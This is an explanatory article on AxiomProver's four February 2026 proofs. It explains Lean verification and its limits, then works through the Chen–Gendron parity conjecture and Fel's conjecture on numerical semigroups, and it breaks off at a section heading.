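# AxiomProver's four mathematical results of February 2026

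## What did Axiom announce in February 2026, and what is a computer-checked proof?

AxiomProver is an AI system that takes a mathematical statement in ordinary language and tries to produce a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Axiom Math (Axiom for short), a startup in Palo Alto, California, is developing it. In early February 2026, the company's staff released four research papers, one of them written with an outside mathematician. Each paper is built around a proof that AxiomProver found.

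Axiom's post of 5 February, *Proof of Concept* (2026), covers only one of the four results, a proof of Fel's conjecture, which is a formula about sets of whole numbers. According to the post, staff gave the system the conjecture and the definitions it needed, then supplied no hints, added no intermediate results and repaired nothing by hand. The company called the work a case study in one workflow and "not a sweeping claim about automating research". The full argument is in Chen, Cummins and colleagues (2026), *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups*, which is dated 3 February, as is the paper on prime numbers, Chen, Cummins and colleagues (2026), *Almost All Primes Are Partially Regular*. By 7 February, Lean users were discussing the news on their chat forum, where Nguyễn (2026), in *AxiomProver solves an open problem*, asked whether the problem was really a big deal. David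 Michael Roberts replied that by then four papers mentioned AxiomProver.

### The four results

The first paper is about k-differentials, geometric objects defined on surfaces such as the sphere and the doughnut. The k-differentials in question each have a parity, even or odd, and the theorem determines which.

The second result, Fel's conjecture, starts from something like a coin problem. Coins worth 3 and 5 can make every whole-number amount except 1, 2, 4 and 7. Fel's formula relates such missing amounts to algebraic quantities that look unrelated.

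The third result is about primes and the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appears throughout number theory. The theorem shows that almost every prime divides none of the numerators in an initial stretch of the sequence.

The fourth is about "dead ends". A whole number is square-free if no square larger than 1 divides it, so 10 is square-free and 12 is not, because 4 divides 12. A dead end is a square-free number that stops being square-free no matter which digit you write after it.

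A conjecture is a statement that someone has proposed as probably true without having a proof. Once it is proved, it is a theorem. In a typical case, Leonid Fel calculated the first four members of an infinite sequence of quantities directly, saw the same polynomials keep reappearing, and conjectured one formula for the whole sequence. Checking thousands more cases would have made the formula more believable, but it would still have been a conjecture.

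An open problem is any question with no known published answer, however many people have tried to answer it. Dawei Chen (a mathematician at Boston College, not the Evan Chen who works at Axiom) and Quentin Gendron published their question in January 2021, in *Towards a classification of connected components of the strata of k-differentials*. In the abstract, they call it "an amusing conjecture in number theory", but their own result on parity depended on it. Chen and colleagues framed the question about primes themselves, in the paper on primes. They call the theorem new "to the best of our knowledge" and describe the methods as standard for experts in the area. Both questions count as open problems, though only the first was already in the literature.

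Two of the results concern density, which measures how common a property is among the whole numbers. If the share of numbers up to X that have the property approaches a fixed value as X grows, that value is the density. Even numbers have density one half. There are infinitely many square numbers, but they have density zero because their share shrinks towards zero, from 0.1 percent of the numbers up to a million to 0.0001 percent of the numbers up to a trillion. Dead ends have a density of about 1.317 × 10⁻⁹, or roughly one number in 760 million. A probabilistic model that Steven Miller and colleagues published in 2024 had pointed to a density about forty thousand times larger.

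Similarly, "almost all primes" means that the share of primes with the property tends to 100 percent, though there can still be infinitely many exceptions. The guarantee can also strengthen slowly. In one version of the theorem on primes, the exceptions make up at most a fraction 10/ln X of the primes up to X. For X below about 22,000, that bound is above 100 percent, so it rules nothing out. At X = 10¹⁰⁰, it still allows exceptions of about 4 percent. The true share of exceptions may be much smaller, since the theorem gives only an upper bound.

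| Paper | Result | Field | Who posed the question, and when | What Lean checked | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parity of k-differentials on the sphere and the doughnut (the Chen–Gendron conjecture) | Algebraic geometry, number theory | Dawei Chen and Quentin Gendron, 2021 | The combinatorial identity at the core, not the steps leading to it | Proved; public as a preprint |
| 2 | Fel's conjecture on numerical semigroups | Combinatorics, commutative algebra | Leonid Fel, preprint 2020, in print 2022 | The statement and the whole proof | Proved; in a journal |
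| 3 | Almost all primes are partially regular | Number theory | The paper's own authors, 2026 | The main theorem, not its corollaries | Proved; Axiom links to a journal version |
| 4 | Density of dead ends among square-free numbers | Number theory | Arose from the 2024 model of Miller and colleagues | The statement and the whole proof, for every number base | Correct, but in print since 1947 |

The *Journal of Combinatorial Theory, Series A* published the second paper, Chen, Lau and colleagues' *Fel's conjecture on syzygies of numerical semigroups* (2026), in volume 224. Axiom Math's post *Primes* has a link marked "Journal" for the third paper. In late May, Axiom counted five journal acceptances for papers with AxiomProver proofs, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), which does not name the journals or the papers.

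Describing these results as "four open problems" needs two qualifications. A 1947 paper by the mathematician L. Mirsky had already answered the question about dead ends. For the Chen–Gendron conjecture, a computer checked only part of the proof, so readers have to check the rest themselves.

### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose and skip the steps they expect a trained reader to fill in. A referee decides whether the gaps are harmless. This usually works well, but referees sometimes miss errors. Formalization means writing the statement and the proof in Lean, with nothing skipped. Leonardo de Moura began developing Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013.

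A very small theorem shows the mechanism. If P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true:

```lean
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The part before `:=` is the formal statement, which is the claim written in Lean. It introduces two arbitrary propositions, P and Q, and a proof `h` that both hold, then sets the goal, Q ∧ P (the symbol ∧ means "and"). The proof comes after `:=`. A proof of an "and" statement must prove the first half and then the second.

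A small program called the kernel makes Lean's final check of a proof. Here the goal is Q ∧ P, so the first item must be a proof of Q and the second a proof of P. Since `h` is a proof of P ∧ Q, its right half, `h.right`, proves Q, and its left half, `h.left`, proves P. The kernel therefore accepts the proof. If the two items were swapped, each would prove the wrong half of the goal, and the kernel would reject the whole theorem.

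A research proof in Lean consists of many steps of this kind. The file for the theorem on primes is about 3,500 lines long. Checking proofs this way is attractive for AI because nobody needs to trust the person or model that wrote them. A language model can produce a wrong argument that might fool a human reader because it is fluent, but fluency doesn't affect the kernel's check. Axiom therefore counts a proof only once Lean's checker has accepted it.

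An author can, deliberately or by mistake, leave part of a Lean proof unproved by writing the keyword `sorry`, which makes Lean accept a step without proof, or by adding a new axiom, which is an assumption that needs no proof. Both are easy to search for, and a careful check includes that search. For the identity at the core of the Chen–Gendron proof, the researchers used AXLE (the Axiom Lean Engine), Axiom's free tool for checking whether a Lean proof proves a given formal statement. The proof contained no `sorry` and used only Lean's three standard axioms.

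Such proofs build on Mathlib, a library of mathematics already written and checked in Lean. Volunteers started it in 2017, and by May 2025 it had over 210,000 theorems and 100,000 definitions. A new proof can use any of them as a single step. Anything else the proof needs has to be written out in the new file. In the paper on primes, Chen and colleagues cite a classical fact about the denominators of Bernoulli numbers instead of proving it. More than 1,000 of the Lean proof's 3,500 lines are needed to prove that fact.

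Mathlib's coverage also influenced the choice of problem. In the paper on Fel's conjecture, Chen and colleagues explain that they picked an open problem they believed was within Mathlib's reach, so that gaps in the library would not get in the way. The success with Fel's conjecture is therefore stronger evidence about problems for which the groundwork exists than about the many areas of mathematics where it doesn't.

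The kernel is also software, so it can have bugs. In 2026 somebody announced a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous question about repeatedly halving and tripling whole numbers. Lean had accepted the disproof, but it exploited a bug in Lean and failed once the developers fixed it. Such bugs limit how certain a computer-checked proof can be, but the limit is modest because anyone can rerun an old proof on a repaired version. The original proof of the theorem on primes used Lean 4.26.0, and its files, listed in Lean's package registry under *Almost all primes are partially regular*, now run on version 4.34.0-rc2.

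### Whether the formal statement is the right one

The kernel determines whether a proof proves the formal statement, but no program verifies that the statement expresses the intended mathematical claim.

In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero because the result must also be a natural number, so 3 − 5 = 0 is a true statement with a valid proof. Someone who had ordinary subtraction in mind could end up with a correct theorem that has nothing to do with the original question. A contradictory assumption can cause the same problem. A theorem about "every prime divisible by four" is true whatever it claims about those primes, because there are none.

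For this reason, a person has to compare the formal statement with the original claim. This is far less work than reading the proof, because the statement and its definitions are usually short. The comparison matters more than usual with AxiomProver, because the system writes the formal statement as well as the proof. AXLE can confirm that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement accurately expresses the original claim.

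Fel's conjecture illustrates what such a reader has to think about. The quantities in it come from syzygies, which are, loosely, relations among the relations in an algebraic structure. Chen and colleagues instead define these quantities using the coefficients of a certain polynomial, without referring to syzygies. They concede that this is "somewhat ad hoc", though sufficient for the theorem. A specialist has to confirm that the two definitions give the same numbers, but can do so fairly quickly.

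The problem about dead ends required a different kind of judgment. The researchers asked for a formula for the density without supplying one, so AxiomProver had to put its own into the formal statement. The kernel would also have accepted a useless formula, such as one that only repeated the definition of density. In base ten, AxiomProver's formula is a sum of 1,024 terms with alternating signs, one for each subset of the ten digits, and each term is a product over all the primes. The researchers used it to calculate the figure of 1.317 × 10⁻⁹.

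## How was the Chen–Gendron conjecture on differentials proved?

The Chen–Gendron conjecture is about whether a certain count of pairs of whole numbers is odd or even. Chen and Gendron needed the answer to work out the parity of k-differentials on the sphere and the doughnut. The proof has two parts. The part that Lean has checked is an identity that turns the count into the difference of two sums. The other part uses 19th-century number theory to determine whether each sum is odd or even.

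### k-differentials and strata

A Riemann surface is a surface on which every small patch has a complex coordinate z. Its genus is its number of holes, so a sphere has genus zero and a doughnut has genus one. A differential is an expression of the form f(z) dz, the kind one integrates, and a k-differential has the form f(z)(dz)ᵏ. When you change coordinates from z to w, each dz brings in a factor of dz/dw, so f is multiplied by (dz/dw)ᵏ.

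The 5-differential z²(z − 1)²(dz)⁵ on the sphere has zeros of order 2 at z = 0 and z = 1. To find its order at infinity, we substitute z = 1/w. Then dz = −dw/w², so (dz)⁵ contributes w⁻¹⁰ and the polynomial contributes w⁻⁴, which makes a pole of order 14. If poles count as negative, the orders add up to 2 + 2 − 14 = −10. For a k-differential on a surface of genus g, the total is always k(2g − 2), which is −2k on the sphere and zero on the doughnut.

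The k-differentials with the same genus and the same list of orders form a stratum. A stratum can have several connected components, which means that you cannot deform some of its members into others without changing the orders. Finding these components is a basic problem in the field, which Maxim Kontsevich and Anton Zorich solved for k = 1 and no poles in *Connected components of the moduli spaces of Abelian differentials with prescribed singularities* (2003). They found that such a stratum has at most three components, distinguished by a symmetry called hyperelliptic and by the spin parity, which is either even or odd. The parity cannot change under continuous deformation, so an even differential and an odd one in the same stratum lie in different components.

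In *Parity of the spin structure defined by a quadratic differential*, Lanneau (2004) showed that for k = 2 the parity is constant on every stratum where it is defined, disproving a conjecture that it could tell a stratum's connected components apart. In *Towards a classification of connected components of the strata of k-differentials*, Chen and Gendron extended the analysis to all k in genus one and above, considering only primitive k-differentials, which are not powers of lower-order differentials. If k is even, all the primitive members of a stratum have the same parity, while if k is odd and greater than 1, both parities occur, with one exception for k = 3 in genus two. Parity is therefore most informative when k is odd, which is also when it is hard to calculate.

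### What spin parity measures

The definition starts with k = 1 and a differential whose orders are all even. Halve the orders, and consider the functions on the surface that obey the following rules:

- Where the differential has a zero of order 2s, the function may have a pole of order at most s.
- Where the differential has a pole of order 2s, the function must have a zero of order at least s.
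- The function has no other poles.

These functions form a vector space of finite dimension, and the spin parity records whether that dimension is even or odd. Johnson proved in 1980 that the spin parity agrees with the Arf invariant, a quantity from topology (*An algebro-geometric perspective on the topology of moduli spaces of differentials*, 2026).

On the sphere with k = 1, the parity is always even. The halved orders add up to −1, so a nonzero function satisfying the conditions would need more zeros than poles, which is impossible. The dimension is therefore 0.

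For larger k, the parity of a k-differential is defined using its k-th root. This root usually has several values on the original surface, and going around a zero can turn one value into another, just as circling the origin turns √z into −√z. The parity is therefore defined as the parity of the root on the canonical cover, the smallest surface lying over the original one on which the root has a single value. For a primitive k-differential, this cover has k sheets.

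The cover can be much more complicated than the surface underneath. The 5-differential above is defined on a sphere, but its canonical cover has genus 2. A typical 11-differential on the sphere with three zeros or poles has a cover of genus 5. Parity is therefore a nontrivial problem even on the sphere, the simplest surface.

### From a surface to a count

Chen and Gendron began with differentials on the sphere that have three zeros or poles, where k is odd. Call the orders 2p, 2q and 2r, so that p + q + r = −k. If k divides one of p, q and r, the parity is even. The harder case is when p, q and r are each coprime to k.

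Here the cover has a symmetry that cycles through its k sheets. This symmetry lets you choose a basis for the space of functions in which each function's zeros and poles form a symmetric pattern. Combining that pattern with the halved orders gives a collection of (k − 3)/2 points on the cover, counted with multiplicity. The symmetry must map this collection to itself, so if the collection contained an ordinary point, it would contain all k of the points the symmetry moves it through. The collection has fewer than k points, so they must all be among the three special points.

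Each basis function therefore corresponds to three non-negative whole numbers that add up to (k − 3)/2 and satisfy a condition on remainders. The dimension of the space is the number of such triples. A change of variables reduces each triple to two numbers.

Let m = (k − 1)/2, and let n be a whole number for which np and q leave the same remainder on division by k. Then Nₖ(n) is the number of pairs (b₁, b₂) such that:

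- b₁ and b₂ are whole numbers from 1 to m
- b₁ + b₂ is at least m + 1
- b₂ and nb₁ leave the same remainder on division by k.

The parity of the k-differential is the parity of Nₖ(n). For the 5-differential z²(z − 1)²(dz)⁵, the halved orders are 1, 1 and −7, so n = 1 and m = 2. The third condition forces b₁ = b₂. The sum of the pair (1, 1) is too small, so only (2, 2) remains. The count is 1, so the 5-differential has odd parity.

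The conjecture gives the general answer. Here ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number, and two numbers are coprime if they have no common factor larger than 1.

**Conjecture (Chen and Gendron).** If k is odd, and n and n + 1 are both coprime to k, then Nₖ(n) has the same parity as ⌊(k + 1)/4⌋.

The parity of the count does not depend on n. For k = 19, the count is 1, 3 or 5 depending on n, and for k = 17 it is 2 or 4. Chen and Gendron proved the case n = 1, where Nₖ(1) is the number of whole numbers from (k + 1)/4 to (k − 1)/2. They also noticed that replacing n by its reciprocal modulo k leaves the count unchanged, since this only swaps the roles of b₁ and b₂. With these two shortcuts, they needed only 32 table entries to check every case up to k = 21. In the acknowledgements, Chen thanks the mathematician Dubi Kelmer for conversations about the conjecture, so at least one person outside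 the pair had given it some attention.

Chen and Gendron did not find a general proof. *Towards a classification of connected components of the strata of k-differentials* came out in *Documenta Mathematica* in 2022, and its abstract still mentioned the conjecture.

### Turning the count into a difference

The proof uses the sum

Fₖ(a) = ⌊(a + m)/k⌋ + ⌊(2a + m)/k⌋ + … + ⌊(ma + m)/k⌋.

Since m is just under half of k, ⌊(ai + m)/k⌋ is ai/k rounded to the nearest whole number. There are no ties because k is odd. So Fₖ(a) is the sum of a/k, 2a/k, …, ma/k, each rounded to the nearest whole number before adding.

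The identity at the core of the proof is

Nₖ(n) = Fₖ(n + 1) − Fₖ(n).

Comparing the two sums term by term shows why it holds. The i-th term changes from ni/k, rounded, to (ni + i)/k, rounded. Because i is at most m, the numerator grows by less than k/2, so the rounded value either stays the same or goes up by 1. It goes up exactly when r ≤ m and r + i ≥ m + 1, where r is the remainder of ni on division by k.

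Those are the conditions for (i, r) to be one of the pairs in the count. If b₁ = i, then b₂ can only be r, so only the two inequalities need checking. They also ensure that r is at least 1, since i is at most m. So each i adds 1 to the difference if it is the first number in one of these pairs, and 0 otherwise.

For k = 5 and n = 1, the fractions 1/5 and 2/5 both round to 0, so F₅(1) = 0. The fractions 2/5 and 4/5 round to 0 and 1, so F₅(2) = 1. The difference is 1, which matches the single pair (2, 2).

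A slightly larger case, k = 11 and n = 3, has m = 5:

| i | 3i/11, rounded | 4i/11, rounded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | F₁₁(3) = 4 | F₁₁(4) = 5 | N₁₁(3) = 1 |

The only difference comes from i = 5, where ni = 15 leaves remainder 4 on division by 11, and (5, 4) is the only valid pair. The conjecture predicts an odd count because ⌊12/4⌋ = 3.

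### Finding the parity with Jacobi symbols

It remains to find whether Fₖ(a) is odd or even when a is coprime to k. Rounding ai/k to the nearest whole number is the same as rounding down and adding 1 if the remainder is more than k/2. So Fₖ(a) = A + B, where A is the sum of ⌊ai/k⌋ for i from 1 to m, and B is the number of those i for which ai leaves a remainder larger than m when divided by k.

Number theorists have long known both quantities, because each can be used to calculate a Jacobi symbol. For an odd prime p that does not divide a, the symbol (a/p) is 1 if some square leaves the same remainder as a on division by p, and −1 if none does. Squares that 11 does not divide leave remainders 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9 on division by 11, so (3/11) = 1 and (7/11) = −1. The Jacobi symbol (a/k) extends this to every odd k by multiplying the symbols for the prime factors of k. The extension is necessary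 because the conjecture covers all odd k, not only primes.

The proof needs two classical lemmas:

- **Gauss–Schering:** (a/k) is 1 if B is even and −1 if B is odd.
- **Eisenstein:** when a is odd and positive, (a/k) is 1 if A is even and −1 if A is odd.

Gauss proved the first lemma in the case of primes. *On new identities of Jacobi sums and related cyclotomic matrices* (2025) credits Jenkins with the extension to Jacobi symbols, published in 1867.

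If a is odd, both lemmas apply. A and B give the same symbol, so they have the same parity and their sum Fₖ(a) is even. For k = 11 and a = 3, A and B are both 2, and F₁₁(3) = 4. For k = 11 and a = 7, A is 7 and B is 3, both odd because the symbol is −1, and F₁₁(7) = 10.

If a is even, Eisenstein's lemma does not apply directly. But a + k is odd, so the lemma shows that Fₖ(a + k) is even. Replacing a by a + k raises each fraction ai/k by i, so Fₖ(a + k) = Fₖ(a) + T, where T = 1 + 2 + … + m. Therefore Fₖ(a) has the same parity as T. For example, when k = 11 and a = 4, T is 15 and F₁₁(4) is 5, both odd.

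In the identity, one of n and n + 1 is odd and the other is even, so one of the two sums is even and the other has the parity of T. Their difference Nₖ(n) therefore has the parity of T for every n, which is why n does not appear in the conjectured answer.

The last step, which completes the proof of the conjecture, compares T with ⌊(k + 1)/4⌋. A sum of whole numbers is odd exactly when it has an odd number of odd terms. There are ⌊(m + 1)/2⌋ odd numbers between 1 and m, and since m = (k − 1)/2, this equals ⌊(k + 1)/4⌋.

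### The identity is weaker than the conjecture

Deriving the conjecture from the identity takes more than routine facts, because the identity does not determine whether anything is odd or even, and it is true in cases where the conjecture's formula is false.

For example, let k = 9 and n = 2. The conjecture does not cover this case because n + 1 = 3 shares a factor with 9. The only valid pair is (2, 4), so N₉(2) = 1, whereas ⌊10/4⌋ = 2, and the parities differ. The identity still holds, with F₉(3) = 3 and F₉(2) = 2. It holds for every odd k ≥ 3 and every natural number n, because the term-by-term comparison does not use the assumption that n and n + 1 are coprime to k.

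The proof does not use that assumption until the two lemmas about Jacobi symbols. Every step specific to the conjecture, including the one where n drops out, comes at that stage. The identity is necessary for this proof, but it cannot be equivalent to the conjecture.

### What the proof settles in geometry

Chen and Gendron had already derived several theorems that assumed the conjecture, so proving it made those theorems unconditional. Their argument extends the result from three zeros or poles to any number. Splitting a zero of order 2p + 2q of a k-differential on the sphere into zeros of orders 2p and 2q adds to its parity the parity of a k-differential with only three zeros or poles, of orders 2p, 2q and −2k − 2p − 2q. Repeating this reduces every list of orders to the three-point case. If an order has a factor in common with k, they pass to an intermediate cover, where a smaller value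 replaces k.

The resulting formula is simple when k is an odd prime:

- If k is one more or one less than a multiple of 8, the parity is always even.
- If k is three more or three less than a multiple of 8, count the halved orders that k does not divide. The parity is odd if there is an odd number of them, and even otherwise.

The 5-differential from earlier falls under the second rule. Its halved orders are 1, 1 and −7, and none of these three numbers is divisible by 5. Three is odd, so the parity is odd, which agrees with the direct count.

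For composite k, only the prime factors of k that differ from a multiple of 8 by three matter. The first count is the number of these factors in k, with repetition. The second count, made for each halved order, is the number of these factors that the halved order shares with k, again with repetition. The k-differential has odd parity if the two counts differ by an odd number for an odd number of halved orders, and even parity otherwise. For example, the 15-differential z⁶(z − 1)²(dz)¹⁵ has halved orders 3, 1 and −19. Both prime factors of 15 are of the relevant kind, so the first count is 2. The second counts are 1, 0 and 0. Only the 1 differs from 2 by an odd number, so the parity is odd.

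On the doughnut, a single stratum can have several components, which mathematicians label with a torsion number d. This is the largest number by which you can divide all the orders and still have the zeros and poles of a function on the doughnut. When there are just two orders, 2s and −2s, the parity is that of d + 1, which Chen and Gendron proved without the conjecture. For more zeros and poles, they attached a sphere to the doughnut, and in that case the parity is given by the sphere formula plus d + 1. This result depended on the conjecture, except for the values of k up to 21 that they had checked.

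The formulas now hold for every odd k. Chen and Gendron could already determine the parity for even k, so spin parity in genus zero and one is settled. The components themselves were already known, and the theorem calculates an invariant of them. The new proof does not answer Chen and Gendron's question of whether hyperelliptic structure and parity together distinguish all the components in genus two and above.

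### What AxiomProver found and what Lean checked

AxiomProver worked on the problem in two phases. In the first, the researchers gave it only the conjecture, and it suggested using Jacobi symbols and supplied the classical lemmas that make the idea work. In the second, they gave it the identity, which was already an exact formula, and asked for a formal statement and a proof in Lean. The researchers say the system received no human feedback, hints or corrections while producing the two Lean files, a claim that covers only the second phase.

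The argument as a whole has four steps, and Lean has checked one of them:

| Step | Source of the argument | Checked in Lean? |
|---|---|---|
| The parity of a three-point k-differential is the parity of Nₖ(n) | Chen and Gendron | No |
| Nₖ(n) = Fₖ(n + 1) − Fₖ(n), which is Lemma 2.5 | AxiomProver's Lean proof | Yes |
| The parity of the sums gives the conjecture, by Lemma 2.4 | AxiomProver's Jacobi-symbol idea and two classical lemmas | No |
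| The conjecture gives the parity in genus zero and one | Chen and Gendron | No |

The researchers explain that Lemma 2.4 depends on the lemmas of Eisenstein and Gauss–Schering, which would have taken extra work to put into Lean. They were testing whether the system could find new proofs, and did not want to spend effort building a library of known results. This is a reasonable choice for an experiment, but it means the computer check covers only the more elementary half of the conjecture's proof, an identity that takes a few paragraphs to prove by hand. The check leaves out the Jacobi-symbol idea, which explains the parity.

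The unchecked half is short, however, and can be proved without Jacobi symbols. Dividing ai by k gives ai = kqᵢ + rᵢ, where rᵢ is the remainder. Since k is odd, summing over i from 1 to m shows that aT has the same parity as A plus the sum of the remainders. Replacing every remainder larger than m by k minus that remainder gives the numbers 1 to m in some order, because a is coprime to k, so the new list adds up to T. Each of the B replacements changes a number's parity, so the sum of the original remainders has the same parity as T + B.

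Therefore aT has the same parity as A + B + T, so Fₖ(a) has the same parity as (a − 1)T. The difference Fₖ(n + 1) − Fₖ(n) has the same parity as nT − (n − 1)T, which is T. This is essentially the calculation behind the classical lemmas. Someone formalizing the whole conjecture in Lean could formalize this calculation directly, without the Jacobi symbol. The geometry in the first and last steps would take much more work to formalize.

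Outsiders could easily test the part that Lean did check. wal.sh's *Lean 4.26.0 on FreeBSD 15.0-RELEASE*, a page on a personal website, documents a successful rebuild of the files on 6 February 2026. Earlier attempts had failed because the Lean tools did not support FreeBSD. On a rented Linux machine, the rebuild took about 20 minutes, nearly all of it spent building Mathlib. The proof itself took about five seconds.

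The proof file has 149 lines and largely follows the argument above. wal.sh lists one lemma that converts the rounded terms into yes-or-no indicators and another that rewrites the count as a sum over i. The researchers had included assumptions about common factors in the task, but the identity does not need them. AxiomProver marked them as unused in its solution, so the Lean proof covers a slightly more general statement than the researchers had asked for.

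In July 2026, the researchers revised their paper. The identity in the revised version was already in the Lean files in February, and Lemma 2.4 is still not proved in Lean.

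## How was Fel's conjecture on numerical semigroups proved?

Fel's conjecture relates the numbers missing from a set to algebraic relations among the numbers that generate it. AxiomProver proved the conjecture by turning both into power series in a new variable t and comparing coefficients.

### Semigroups and their gaps

A numerical semigroup is a set of non-negative whole numbers that contains 0, is closed under addition and leaves out only finitely many numbers. For example, coins worth 3 and 5 can make the amounts 0, 3, 5, 6 and every whole number from 8 upwards, and these amounts form a numerical semigroup. Mathematicians write it as ⟨3, 5⟩ and call 3 and 5 its generators. A general semigroup ⟨d₁, …, dₘ⟩ has m generators, which have no common factor larger than 1. None of the generators can be made by adding copies of the others.

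The missing numbers are the gaps, which for ⟨3, 5⟩ are 1, 2, 4 and 7. Fel's formula uses the gap power sums Gᵣ, where Gᵣ is the sum of the r-th powers of the gaps. G₀ is the number of gaps and G₁ is their sum. For ⟨3, 5⟩, G₀ = 4, G₁ = 14 and G₂ = 1 + 4 + 16 + 49 = 70.

### The Hilbert series and the syzygies

The Hilbert series of a semigroup is a power series with one term zˢ for each member s. For ⟨3, 5⟩ it begins 1 + z³ + z⁵ + z⁶ + z⁸. Multiplying the series by 1 − zᵈ for every generator d always gives a polynomial, called the Hilbert numerator Q(z).

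For ⟨3, 5⟩, the numerator is easy to find. Three 5s can replace five 3s, so every member of the semigroup is 3a + 5b for exactly one pair of non-negative whole numbers with a at most 4. The Hilbert series is therefore

(1 + z³ + z⁶ + z⁹ + z¹²)/(1 − z⁵) = (1 − z¹⁵)/((1 − z³)(1 − z⁵)),

which gives Q(z) = 1 − z¹⁵.

The exponent 15 is the degree of an algebraic relation. If x = u³ and y = u⁵, then x⁵ and y³ both equal u¹⁵. Every other polynomial relation between x and y follows from x⁵ = y³. A basic relation of this kind is called a first syzygy.

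With more generators, the relations can have relations of their own. For ⟨4, 5, 6⟩, set x = u⁴, y = u⁵ and w = u⁶. The basic relations are y² − xw = 0, of degree 10, and x³ − w² = 0, of degree 12. Multiplying y² − xw by x³ − w² gives the same polynomial in either order, and this identity is a relation between the two relations, called a second syzygy, of degree 22. The Hilbert numerator is 1 − z¹⁰ − z¹² + z²². In general, Q starts with 1, then has a negative term for each first syzygy, a positive term for each second syzygy, and so on with alternating signs.

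Fel combined the degrees into alternating power sums Cₙ. Cₙ is the sum of the n-th powers of the degrees of the first syzygies, minus the same sum for the second syzygies, plus the sum for the third, and so on. For example, Cₙ = 15ⁿ for ⟨3, 5⟩ and Cₙ = 10ⁿ + 12ⁿ − 22ⁿ for ⟨4, 5, 6⟩.

Multiplying each coefficient of the polynomial 1 − Q by the n-th power of the corresponding exponent and adding the results also gives Cₙ. A first and a second syzygy of the same degree cancel in Q, but they also cancel in Cₙ, so the cancellation does not change the result. The Lean statement can therefore use the coefficients of a polynomial without defining syzygies.

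The earliest of these sums do not depend on the gaps. Write D for the product of the generators. Fel had already shown in 2017 that C₀ = 1, that C₁ to Cₘ₋₂ are all zero, and that Cₘ₋₁ = (−1)ᵐ(m − 1)!D. The gaps first affect Cₘ. To study the sums from there on, Fel (2020), in *Genera of numerical semigroups and polynomial identities for degrees of syzygies*, removed the predictable factors and gave what was left the name Kₚ:

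Cₘ₊ₚ = (−1)ᵐ · (m + p)!/p! · D · Kₚ, for p = 0, 1, 2, …

For ⟨3, 5⟩, where m = 2 and D = 15, this gives Kₚ = 15ᵖ⁺¹/((p + 1)(p + 2)). So K₀ = 7.5 and K₁ = 37.5. Fel's conjecture is a formula for Kₚ in terms of the generators and the gaps.

### The polynomials Tₙ

The formula also uses a family of polynomials, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, which *Symmetric polynomials associated with numerical semigroups* (Fel, 2020) defines using alternating sums. With two variables, the definition starts from (x + y)ⁿ − xⁿ − yⁿ. Every term in its expansion contains both x and y, so dividing it by xy leaves a polynomial. Dividing that by n(n − 1) gives Tₙ₋₂. For n = 3, the starting expression is 3xy(x + y), so T₁ = (x + y)/2.

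With more variables, the starting point has one term for each subset of the variables. Each term is the total of the variables in the subset, raised to the n-th power, with a plus or minus sign that depends on the size of the subset. The sum of these terms is divisible by the product of all m variables, and dividing it by that product and by n!/(n − m)! gives Tₙ₋ₘ.

If Xₖ is the sum of the k-th powers of the variables, the first few polynomials are:

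- T₀ = 1
- T₁ = X₁/2
- T₂ = (3X₁² + X₂)/12
- T₃ = (X₁³ + X₁X₂)/8

These expressions are the same for any number of variables. Fel's formula uses them with two substitutions for Xₖ. Tₙ(σ) uses σₖ, the sum of the k-th powers of the generators, and Tₙ(δ) uses δₖ = (σₖ − 1)/2ᵏ.

In every term of Tₙ, the subscripts of the X's add up to n, counting repeated factors, so the powers of 2 in the δₖ combine into a single factor of 2ⁿ. Therefore 2ⁿTₙ(δ) is Tₙ with σₖ − 1 in place of each Xₖ. The proof uses the fact that subtracting 1 from every power sum has the same effect as removing a variable equal to 1.

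### Fel's formula

**Theorem (conjectured by Fel).** For every numerical semigroup and every p ≥ 0,

Kₚ = Σ (p choose r) · Tₚ₋ᵣ(σ) · Gᵣ + 2ᵖ⁺¹/(p + 1) · Tₚ₊₁(δ),

where r runs from 0 to p, and (p choose r) is the number of ways to choose r things from p.

For ⟨3, 5⟩, σ₁ = 8 and σ₂ = 34, so δ₁ = 3.5 and δ₂ = 8.25. When p = 0, the formula gives

K₀ = G₀ + 2T₁(δ) = 4 + 3.5 = 7.5.

When p = 1, it gives

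K₁ = G₁ + T₁(σ)G₀ + 2T₂(δ) = 14 + 16 + 7.5 = 37.5.

Both agree with the values from the syzygies. The formula and the syzygies also agree for the other two semigroups in this table:

| Semigroup | Gaps | Hilbert numerator | K₀ | K₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨3, 5⟩ | 1, 2, 4, 7 | 1 − z¹⁵ | 7.5 | 37.5 |
| ⟨4, 5, 6⟩ | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 1 − z¹⁰ − z¹² + z²² | 11 | 70.67 |
| ⟨3, 4, 5⟩ | 1, 2 | 1 − z⁸ − z⁹ − z¹⁰ + z¹³ + z¹⁴ | 7.5 | 32.17 |

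The numerator for ⟨4, 5, 6⟩ factors as (1 − z¹⁰)(1 − z¹²). Semigroups whose numerators split into m − 1 factors of this form are complete intersections. Fel's polynomials came from this case, where the syzygy sums Cₙ equal the alternating sums he used to define the polynomials. For ⟨4, 5, 6⟩, the variables in those sums are 10 and 12. Fel's conjecture also covers semigroups whose numerators don't split this way, such as ⟨3, 4, 5⟩.

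The gap power sums G₀, G₁, G₂ and so on can also be computed from the generators and K₀, K₁, K₂ and so on. They can be found in order because the formula for Kₚ contains Gₚ with coefficient 1, and the other gap power sums in it have lower subscripts. For ⟨3, 5⟩, subtracting 3.5 from K₀ gives G₀, the number of gaps.

A semigroup has only finitely many syzygies, so its infinitely many gap power sums cannot all be independent. Fel calculated how many are independent, taking the generators as given. For semigroups of the same general type as ⟨3, 4, 5⟩, with three first syzygies and two second syzygies, three of the sums are independent, and some polynomial equation relates any four of the sums.

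### How Fel arrived at the conjecture

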